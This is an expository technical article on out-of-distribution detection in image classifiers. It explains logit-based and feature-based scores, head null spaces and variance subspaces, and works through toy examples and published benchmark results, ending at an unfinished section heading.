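# Which latent features determine whether a deep network treats an input as out-of-distribution

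## What does it mean for a network to treat an input as out-of-distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data used to train a machine-learning model. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, and most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal and vehicle will return one of those ten labels even for a photograph of a saucepan, and a medical or driving system that acts on such a label can do harm. Engineers therefore add a detector, a rule that accepts some inputs as in-distribution (ID) and flags the rest. Most detectors use the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, rather than the picture itself, so whether an input is flagged depends on which of those numbers the detector uses and how it weights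 them.

The usual starting point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed flagging inputs for which the classifier's highest class probability is low. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Both methods still serve as baselines, and *MahaVar* (2026) compares its new detector with each. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks, later variants of the Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest error on six.

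### From an image to class probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. When a ResNet-18, a common image network, processes one of these images $x$, the last layer before the class scores outputs 512 numbers, which form the feature vector $z$. The layers that produce $z$ make up the encoder $e$, so $z = e(x)$.

The final step is much simpler than the encoder. The linear head is a matrix $W$ with one row $w_c$ for each class $c$, together with a constant $b_c$ per class. It turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, the logit:

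$$f_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction in the 512-dimensional feature space, and moving $z$ along a class's row raises that class's logit. The ten rows span at most 10 dimensions, so $z$ can also move in at least 502 other dimensions without changing any logit.

None of the ten outputs stands for "unfamiliar". The probabilities add up to one whatever the input, and some class always comes first. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball. A network can give most of the probability to one class even when the input is strange, because exponentials magnify small differences between logits. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is larger by 5, the tenth class receives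 94% of the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. Bendale and Boult point out that a cut-off on the top probability rejects uncertain predictions, but an input from an unknown class can still produce a high top probability.

### Scores read from the logits

A detector outside the classifier computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for an input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. In all the formulas below, a larger score means a more familiar input, so the detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. Practitioners usually choose $\tau$ using only familiar data, so that the detector accepts a high share of it, typically 95%. Saying that a network "treats" an input as OOD is shorthand for saying that the input gets a low score. Such a detector is post-hoc, meaning that it works on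 a trained classifier without changing it.

Three of the basic scores use only the logits. They are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit, and the negative energy, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c f_c \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score and derived its relation to the MSP and the maximum logit: $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Suppose one image has logits 9, 2 and 1 in a three-class problem and another has 4, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are identical, so the MSP is 0.999 for both. The negative energy, $S_{\text{energy}}$, is about 9 for the first and about 4 for the second, so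 a threshold of 6 separates them.

The same thing happens with real images. Liu and colleagues gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number from another dataset, SVHN. The CIFAR-10 image had a top probability of 1.0 and a negative energy of 11.19, while the house number had a top probability of 0.99 and a negative energy of 7.11. An MSP threshold of 0.95 would accept the house number and a negative-energy threshold of 9 would flag it, although both scores are computed from the same ten logits of the same network.

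MSP can also make the opposite mistake and flag familiar images as out-of-distribution. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observed that a classifier with many similar classes divides its probability among them, so an ordinary picture gets a low top probability merely because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the maximum logit instead. This raised the average AUROC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct.

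### Scores read from the features

Other detectors bypass the head and ask where $z$ lies in relation to the training features. The simplest version needs no statistics. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divide every feature vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. They then measure the distance $r_k$ from the test vector to the $k$-th closest training vector, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, and use

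$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -r_k$$

This measure treats a step of a given size the same in every direction. But training features vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step that is common in one direction may be very unusual in another.

The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For $m$ features, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the $m \times m$ table of these values, with the variances on the diagonal. It describes the shape of the cloud that the training features form. The cloud's axes are called its principal components. The first is the direction along which the points spread most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, giving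 $m$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$.

The Mahalanobis distance from a mean $\mu$ measures the displacement along each of these axes in units of the usual spread there:

$$d^2(z,\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = \sum_j \frac{\big(u_j \cdot (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

In a two-dimensional cloud of points with variance 4 along one axis and 0.04 along the other, a point two units from the mean has Mahalanobis distance 1 if it lies along the wide axis and 10 if it lies along the narrow one. Even a small departure from the mean along a low-variance direction is therefore treated as unusual.

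For a classifier, one mean is too few. Lee and colleagues compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class, subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and estimate one shared covariance matrix from what is left. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \, d^2(z, \mu_c)$$

They justify it by treating each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, with the same shape for all classes. Under that assumption the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax over a linear head. Expanding the square shows where the distance and the softmax part ways:

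$$d^2(z,\mu_c) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps it, so the score can change when $z$ moves in ways that don't affect the class probabilities. The Gaussian assumption is only an approximation. When Sun and colleagues ran a standard normality test on each class's features, the features failed it.

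### Measuring a detector

Two metrics recur throughout this literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing gives 50%. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

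Suppose that a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Eighteen of the ID images score 8 or more, and the other two score 5 and 3. The OOD images score 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1. A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 95%, but it also accepts two of the five OOD images, so FPR@95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. That is true of 95 of the 100 pairs here: all 90 that include one of the eighteen high-scoring ID images, three that include the ID image at 5, and two that include the one at 3. AUROC is therefore 95%, even though the detector accepts 40% of the OOD images at the threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images.

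The term "false positive rate" is used here with ID as the positive class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark, treats OOD as the positive class instead. Its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, that share is 10%. AUROC is the same under both conventions. All FPR@95 figures below treat ID as positive.

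Sun and colleagues applied several detectors to one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much the choice of score matters by giving the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted (FPR@95).

| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | LSUN (scenes) | iSUN (scenes) | Textures | Places365 (scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
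| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

The energy and Mahalanobis scores have nearly the same average, but they often disagree about individual images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the energy score accepts 54% of the images and the Mahalanobis score accepts 9%, so the two detectors disagree on at least 45% of them. On LSUN, the Mahalanobis score accepts more images than the energy score, and the gap is even larger.

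The choice of layer also matters. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Lee and colleagues found that the plain distance on penultimate features failed to flag 45% of the house numbers, compared with 68% for MSP. When they also changed each input slightly to raise its score and combined distances from all layers, the figure fell below 4%.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two separate axes. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has never learned the concept. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a driving system encounters familiar objects at night.

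Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious change of appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near (other everyday objects, from the same source of images) and handwritten digits are far. For ImageNet-1k, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious way to draw the line by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how hard they were for detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. The changes in how methods rank between near-OOD and far-OOD are more informative. With a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score has a higher AUROC than MSP on far-OOD images (90.2% against 85.2%) but a lower one on near-OOD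 images (71.1% against 76.0%).

Current detectors mostly fail on out-of-distribution inputs that are closest to the training data. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". Because these images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. The best pairing of a supervised network with a detector still accepted 64.4% of them as in-distribution. EVA02-L, one of the networks tested, accepted 65.0% of these images with its best detector for them, but only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs with its best detector for those.

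### Outside the distribution, inside the task

Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the detector's purpose. If the training photographs were all sharp, a blurred photograph of a dog is literally out-of-distribution, but Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes the same position and reports that existing detectors rely so heavily on appearance that they often flag such images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes detectors meant to find new classes, which should accept every altered image of a known class, from detectors meant to prevent errors, which should accept only the altered images that the classifier labels correctly.

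In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images, adding heavy random noise to every training image so that the networks would also cope with real radar. They then applied the nearest-neighbour detector, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of such noisy images. For one network, model A, the detector flagged 1.6% of new noisy images but 66.2% of clean simulated ones, even though more than half of the clean images were the originals of the noisy training copies. The flags were correct in that training had included no clean images, but they barely predicted the network's errors. Model A correctly classified 98.2% of the flagged clean images and 98.9% of those that passed.

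Real radar images showed the opposite pattern. The detector flagged only 30.2% of them, and model A's accuracy fell to 69.0%. The flag was still somewhat informative, since accuracy was 52.2% on the flagged images and 76.3% on the rest. But across 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the share of images accepted correlated significantly with accuracy on just one of the four radar test sets, and that correlation was modest (0.36, where 1 would be perfect). These results cover one detector on one type of network, and Rainey and colleagues conclude only that their method is a poor proxy for accuracy. Li, Lu and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), that having unusual features or producing uncertain predictions is different from coming from another distribution.

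## Which directions in feature space separate the classes, and which does the classifier ignore?

A detector that uses only the logits can't use information that the head discards. Because the head is linear, we can calculate exactly which changes in $z$ affect the class probabilities, which affect only the logits, and which affect neither. A separate calculation on the training features finds the directions along which the classes differ and those along which the features hardly vary.

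A classifier with three features and two classes is small enough to work out by hand. Its head has no constants, and its matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the first logit equals the first feature and the second logit equals the second feature. The mean feature vector is $(4,0,0)$ for class 1 and $(0,4,0)$ for class 2, and the two classes are equally common. In both classes the third feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and it is uncorrelated with the other two.

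### Directions that change no logit

Adding a vector $v$ to the features $z$ adds $Wv$ to the logits. The null space of $W$ is the set of all $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, so adding any vector in it to $z$ changes no logit. In the small example, the null space consists of the multiples of $(0,0,1)$.

With $m$ features and $C$ classes, the null space has at least $m - C$ dimensions, because the classifier's weight matrix has $C$ rows, which can constrain at most $C$ dimensions. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space have no effect on the logits. But the vision transformer that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested in *WDiscOOD* has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its null space may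 contain only the zero vector.

Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, make the split with a pair of projections, which simplify to

$$P_{\text{row}} = W^\dagger W \qquad P_{\text{null}} = I - W^\dagger W$$

The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. $P_{\text{row}}z$ is the part of the feature vector that lies in the row space of $W$ (the span of its rows), and $P_{\text{null}}z$ is the rest. Since $WP_{\text{null}}z = 0$, $z$ and $P_{\text{row}}z$ have the same logits and therefore the same scores computed from them, including MSP, the maximum logit and the energy. In the example, $(4,0,1)$ splits into $(4,0,0)$, which the head uses, and $(0,0,1)$, which it ignores.

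The ignored part can be substantial in a real network. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the row space takes up 10 of the 512 dimensions. Those ten dimensions held 72.2% of the squared length of familiar feature vectors and 65.3% for unfamiliar ones, so more than a quarter of the squared length of familiar features had no influence on the logits. A vector pointing in a random direction would have about 2% of its squared length in the row space, which shows that the encoder concentrates its features in the directions that affect the logits.

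Such percentages depend on the origin from which one measures length. The constants $b$ shift the logits, so the zero vector is not a natural centre. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore move the origin to $o = -W^\dagger b$. If $W$ has rank $C$, so that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others, the logits are exactly $W(z - o)$.

Earlier layers can have null spaces too. In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) add strong noise from a null space to an image. The image looks badly corrupted to a person, but the network's output stays the same. If the noise lies in the null space of the first layer, which multiplies the pixels directly, every later feature is also unchanged, so no detector using those features can detect the noise. If only the final head cancels the change, the feature vector still differs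 and a detector can use the difference. Cook and colleagues extend the argument to deeper layers, but it is less secure there because the layers in between are nonlinear, so adding two images doesn't simply add their features.

### The direction that softmax cancels

Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves the converse, that two sets of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a constant. The ratio of two class probabilities is $e^{f_i - f_j}$, so equal probabilities imply equal gaps between the logits. A movement $v$ therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged exactly when it changes every logit by the same amount, that is, when $Wv = \alpha\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of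 ones.

Null-space movements satisfy this with $\alpha = 0$. Zöngür and colleagues add the direction

$$p = W^\dagger \mathbf{1}$$

(written without a subscript, unlike the class probabilities $p_c$). It has the required property only if some combination of the columns of $W$ equals $\mathbf{1}$. Rank $C$ is enough to ensure this, since then $W^\dagger = W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}$ and

$$Wp = WW^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

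A ResNet-50 can meet the rank condition, but the vision transformer with 768 features can't, because its head has rank at most 768. For the transformer, $W^\dagger\mathbf{1}$ may be only the best approximation to a direction that raises all 1,000 logits equally, so moving along it may change the probabilities.

In the small example $WW^\top$ is the identity matrix, so $p = W^\top\mathbf{1} = (1,1,0)$. Moving along $p$ raises both logits together. The effect on the energy score is just as simple:

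$$S_{\text{energy}}(z + \alpha p) = \log\sum_c e^{f_c + \alpha} = S_{\text{energy}}(z) + \alpha$$

The three-class images discussed earlier, with logits 9, 2, 1 and 4, −3, −4, differ by such a shift, with $\alpha = 5$. For a head of rank $C$, the null space and $p$ together span $m - C + 1$ dimensions in which the probabilities stay constant. The ResNet-50 has 1,049 of these dimensions and 999 in which the probabilities can change.

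Training on the class labels does not directly move features in any of these directions. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives that the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. The vector of these differences, $g$, has entries that sum to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The gradient with respect to the features is $W^\top g$, which lies in the row space and so has no null-space part. It is also perpendicular to $p$, since $p \cdot W^\top g = \mathbf{1} \cdot g = 0$. Features can still drift along the ignored directions during training because the same encoder weights produce all parts of the feature vector.

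### Ranking the remaining directions

Between the directions that matter most to the head and those that don't matter at all lie many with a small effect. The singular value decomposition puts them in order. It writes the head as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space and the $a_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of logits. Since $Wv_i = \sigma_i a_i$, moving $z$ one unit along $v_i$ moves the logit vector by a distance $\sigma_i$. Directions with a large singular value $\sigma_i$ have a strong effect on the logits, and those with $\sigma_i = 0$ span the null space.

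The singular value decomposition of $W$ ranks directions by their effect on the logits, which can differ from their effect on the probabilities. In the small example, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0. Because the first two are equal, the decomposition does not distinguish $(1,1,0)$, which never changes the probabilities, from $(1,-1,0)$, which changes them as fast as any direction can. Subtracting the average row of $W$ from each row removes the shift common to all logits. The rows become $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and the singular values become 1, 0 and 0, with the 1 belonging to $(1,-1,0)$.

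In trained networks this correction may make little difference. Zöngür and colleagues found that for many networks $p$ lines up almost perfectly with the $v_i$ that has the smallest non-zero singular value. They suggest that the head learns to ignore this direction because it is irrelevant to the loss, and the algebra supports this. For each training image, the gradient for row $w_c$ is the gradient for logit $c$ multiplied by $z$. The row gradients sum to zero over the classes, so gradient descent on the loss alone leaves the sum of the rows unchanged. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, then pulls that sum towards zero. Once the sum is small, no unit step in feature space can raise all the logits together by much.

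A detector that splits the space by singular value also needs a cut-off. Zöngür and colleagues call the top $k$ directions "decisive" and the rest "insignificant". They choose $k$ so that the two parts of a training feature vector have, on average, nearly the same length. When they classified images from the decisive part alone, accuracy had levelled off by this $k$, so the remaining directions contribute little to classification even though they carry about as much of the features' length. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the directions that account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. This rule needs only $W$, without the training features that the equal-length rule requires.

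*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses a split that keeps far less of $z$. It separates the part along the weight vector of the predicted class from everything perpendicular to it, and describes the perpendicular part as what the classifier discards. The predicted class's own logit does not depend on the perpendicular part, but the other logits can. In the small example, the predicted class for $(5,1,0)$ is class 1, whose weight vector is $(1,0,0)$. The perpendicular part is $(0,1,0)$, which raises the logit of class 2 by one.

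### Splitting the space by variance

The training features offer a way to divide the space without looking at the head at all. Let $q_c$ be the share of training inputs in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the class mean and $\mu$ the overall mean. The deviation of a feature vector from the overall mean has a part inside its class and a part between classes:

$$z - \mu = (z - \mu_c) + (\mu_c - \mu)$$

Multiplying this out and averaging gives the covariance matrix. The cross terms vanish, because $z - \mu_c$ averages to zero within each class. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, write the result as

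$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c q_c(\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top}_{\Sigma_{\text{between}}} + \underbrace{\sum_c q_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid c\big]}_{\Sigma_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-class part has rank at most $C-1$. It is built from the $C$ vectors $\mu_c - \mu$, and these satisfy $\sum_c q_c(\mu_c - \mu) = 0$, because $\mu$ is the weighted average of the class means. Any one of them therefore follows from the others, and together they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In the small example $\mu = (2,2,0)$, the two deviations are $(2,-2,0)$ and $(-2,2,0)$, and

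$$\Sigma_{\text{between}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 & 0 \\ -4 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank one. The class means differ only along $(1,-1,0)$.

The share of total variance that lies within classes depends heavily on the data. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, each with a single visual style. Within-class variation made up at most 7% of the variance for five of them, including satellite and tissue images, but 89.5% for photographs of rocks.

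A large distance between class means doesn't by itself make a direction good for telling classes apart, because the classes may also be widely spread along it. The Fisher ratio, which Chen and colleagues use to choose their directions, takes both into account:

$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{between}}\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{within}}\, v}$$

The differences between class means span at most $C-1$ dimensions. $J$ is zero along any direction perpendicular to all of these differences, as it is for the third feature in the example. Chen and colleagues call the remaining space residual and expect it to hold properties that all the familiar classes share.

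The class means and the probabilities each vary along at most $C-1$ independent directions, but the algebra doesn't require these to be the same directions. They are the same in the example because I chose its weights to match its means.

In trained networks, the directions that separate the classes and the directions the classifier uses tend to move closer together under neural collapse. In neural collapse, each class's features gather at their mean, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with these means.

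### Ignored by the head is not the same as low in variance

Which directions the head ignores depends only on $W$, while which directions have low variance depends only on the training features. The third feature in the example is both ignored and low-variance, but either property can change without the other. If its standard deviation were 3 instead of 0.1, the head would still ignore it, but a value of 1 would be ordinary. If the first row of $W$ were $(1,0,5)$, the variance would stay at 0.01, but a unit step along the third feature would raise the first logit by 5.

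Detectors based on these properties therefore use different subspaces. *ViM* compares the null space of the head with the residual space that remains after removing the principal components with the most variation. Zöngür and colleagues tested whether training makes the two agree. They took the softmax-invariant direction $p$ of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has no effect on the probabilities, and projected it onto the singular directions of $W$ and the principal components of the training features. It matched the singular direction with the smallest non-zero singular value, but it also overlapped with many high-variance principal components, most of all the first, along which the features varied most.

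This comparison covers one direction in one network, and $p$ lies outside the null space because it changes the logits. Peng and colleagues studied the null space itself by projecting features with $P_{\text{null}}$ and measuring how far they scatter around their class mean. They used versions of CIFAR in which some classes have many training images and others few. The scatter was often larger for the rare classes, so how much features vary in the null space can differ between classes.

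The classifier head also responds to directions in which the training features vary little, as a count of dimensions shows. In the ResNet-50 that Zöngür and colleagues studied, 512 principal components account for 95% of the variance, which leaves 1,536 low-variance dimensions. If $W$ has rank 1,000, its row space and this low-variance space must share at least $1{,}000 + 1{,}536 - 2{,}048 = 488$ dimensions. The head responds to movement in all of these, though perhaps weakly in some.

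### Four unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the small classifier assigns four unfamiliar inputs to class 1. The last column of the table gives the third feature's contribution, $(z_3/0.1)^2$, to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

| Feature vector | Logits | MSP | $S_{\text{energy}}$ | Third feature's Mahalanobis term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0,1)$ | 4, 0 | 0.982 | 4.02 | 100 |
| $(5,1,0)$ | 5, 1 | 0.982 | 5.02 | 0 |
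| $(1,0,0)$ | 1, 0 | 0.731 | 1.31 | 0 |
| $(4,0,0)$ | 4, 0 | 0.982 | 4.02 | 0 |

The input at $(4,0,1)$ has the same logits as the mean of class 1, so no threshold on MSP or energy can distinguish it from a typical member of that class. Its third feature, however, is ten standard deviations from the mean. A detector can find this input only by using a direction that the head ignores.

The input at $(5,1,0)$ is the mean of class 1 plus $p$. It has the same class probabilities as the class mean, but its energy score is exactly one higher. An energy detector treats higher scores as more familiar, so it accepts this input and rates it as more typical than the class mean. Liu and colleagues argue that training gives familiar inputs high values of $S_{\text{energy}}$. An unfamiliar input can also score highly if its features shift far enough along $p$, because the loss acts directly only on the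 gaps between logits, not on their shared level.

At $(1,0,0)$, the feature that marks class 1 has only a quarter of its usual strength. Both logit-based scores fall, the energy from 4.02 to 1.31 and the MSP from 0.982 to 0.731. A detector that used only the third feature would detect nothing unusual.

The full Mahalanobis distance also includes the first two features, so whether it flags $(5,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$ depends on how much those features vary within a class. If they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared distances of the four inputs from the nearest class mean are 100, 8, 36 and 0. For Gaussian features, 95% of a class lies within a squared distance of about 7.8 from its mean, so a threshold at that value flags every input except $(4,0,0)$. With a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of $(5,1,0)$ falls to 2 and the detector accepts it.

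No detector that uses only these three features can separate $(4,0,0)$ from a familiar input with the same values. The picture may look nothing like class 1, but the encoder has mapped it exactly onto the class mean. An earlier layer may still preserve the difference, but if the first layer has already removed it, it can only be found in the pixels.

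## Do the directions a classifier ignores reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The input at $(4,0,1)$ in the small example differs from a typical member of class 1 only along a feature that the head ignores. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina et al., 2025) describes the possibility of such inputs as a vulnerability of the energy score. Algebra shows that these inputs can exist, but experiments are needed to show whether real unfamiliar images shift the features along ignored directions, and whether the shift is large enough to detect.

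### Why the Mahalanobis distance works

Lee and colleagues justified the Mahalanobis distance by treating each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, which made the distance look like another measure of the classifier's confidence. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) argues that this assumption is implausible. A softmax head compares features with weight vectors through inner products, so each class tends to spread outwards from the origin along its own direction, and classes stretched in different directions can't share a covariance matrix. In a handwritten-digit network with two features in its last layer, the contours of the distance clearly didn't match the classes. Yet the distance worked very well in networks with hundreds of features. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that this was due to the extra dimensions, with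 a few directions holding nearly all the variance and the information about classes, and the many others helping with detection.

They examined a 512-feature ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After subtracting the nearest class mean from each feature vector, they found that the first few principal components accounted for almost all the variance. They then fed the network images of house numbers from SVHN. The features of these images spread more widely than those of CIFAR-10 images, even along components where the CIFAR-10 features hardly vary. Li and Li had earlier reported a similar result for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

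To measure how much these components contribute to detection, Kamoi and Kobayashi split the distance. The squared distance is a sum with one term per principal component, and the partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only the terms in a chosen set $A$:

$$d_A^2(z,\mu) = \sum_{j \in A} \frac{\big(u_j \cdot (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The partial squared distances for components 1 to 9 and 10 to 512 add up to the full squared distance from the same mean. Kamoi and Kobayashi say that splitting after the ninth component is arbitrary. The first nine components account for about 70% of the variance.

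They also tried a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which discards the class labels and fits a single Gaussian to all the training features:

$$S_{\text{marginal}} = -(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$, whereas the original, class-conditional distance uses the class means and only $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. The two distances can differ sharply. In the small example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two features, the point $(2,2,0)$ halfway between the classes has a squared class-conditional distance of 32 from the nearest class mean. But this point is also the overall mean, so its marginal distance is 0, which makes it the most familiar point under the marginal score.

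The table compares these distances on the CIFAR-10 network, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Its second column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier (logistic regression) that uses only the listed components.

| Principal components | Classification accuracy (%) | Class-conditional distance, AUROC (%) | Marginal distance, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 94.1 | 88.09 | not given |
| 10–512 | 20.5 | 94.05 | 93.94 |
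| All 512 | 94.1 | 93.92 | 93.92 |

The 20.5% classification accuracy and 94.05% AUROC in the second row concern different directions. The classification test did not subtract class means, so it uses the components of $\Sigma$, while the class-conditional distance uses those of $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. The classes could still differ along components 10 to 512 of $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$. The marginal distance does use the same 503 directions as the classification test, and its AUROC is 93.94%. So for this network and this pair of datasets, directions that are nearly useless for classification detect house numbers as well as the full distance does, though their 20.5% accuracy is still twice that of guessing.

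The components after the first nine match the full distance, which is less surprising than it looks. Each term of the squared distance is a squared displacement divided by its average over the training data, so each term averages 1 on that data. The first nine components therefore contribute only 9 of the average total of 512, and dropping them could hardly change the score for a familiar image.

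The comparison with components 1 to 9 is more informative, but it compares 503 directions with nine. Suppose the features were independent Gaussians and unfamiliar inputs had 1.5 times the usual variance in every direction. The average squared distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs would differ by about one standard deviation with nine directions and by about eight with 503. Together, the low-variance directions could therefore detect unfamiliar inputs better even if each one revealed no more than a class-separating direction does. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not compare equal numbers of directions.

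Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the comparison of the marginal and class-conditional distances on two architectures, three training datasets and three unfamiliar datasets for each training dataset. They used Lee and colleagues' full method, which alters the input slightly and combines the distances from all layers with fitted weights. The two distances scored within 0.8 points of each other in all 18 cases. However, they had fitted the weights to images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images. When they fitted the weights on SVHN instead and tested a CIFAR-100 ResNet on LSUN scenes, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 76.7% and the class-conditional distance had one of 43.4%, which is worse than guessing.

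Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, explain how this can happen. A detector fitted to one unfamiliar dataset may learn to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliarity in general. In their tests on CIFAR-100 networks, a linear detector trained on the features reached 94.5% on new images from a dataset used in its training, but 74.7% on other datasets. The results in the table above avoid this problem because the single-layer distances use no unfamiliar images.

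### Null space analysis

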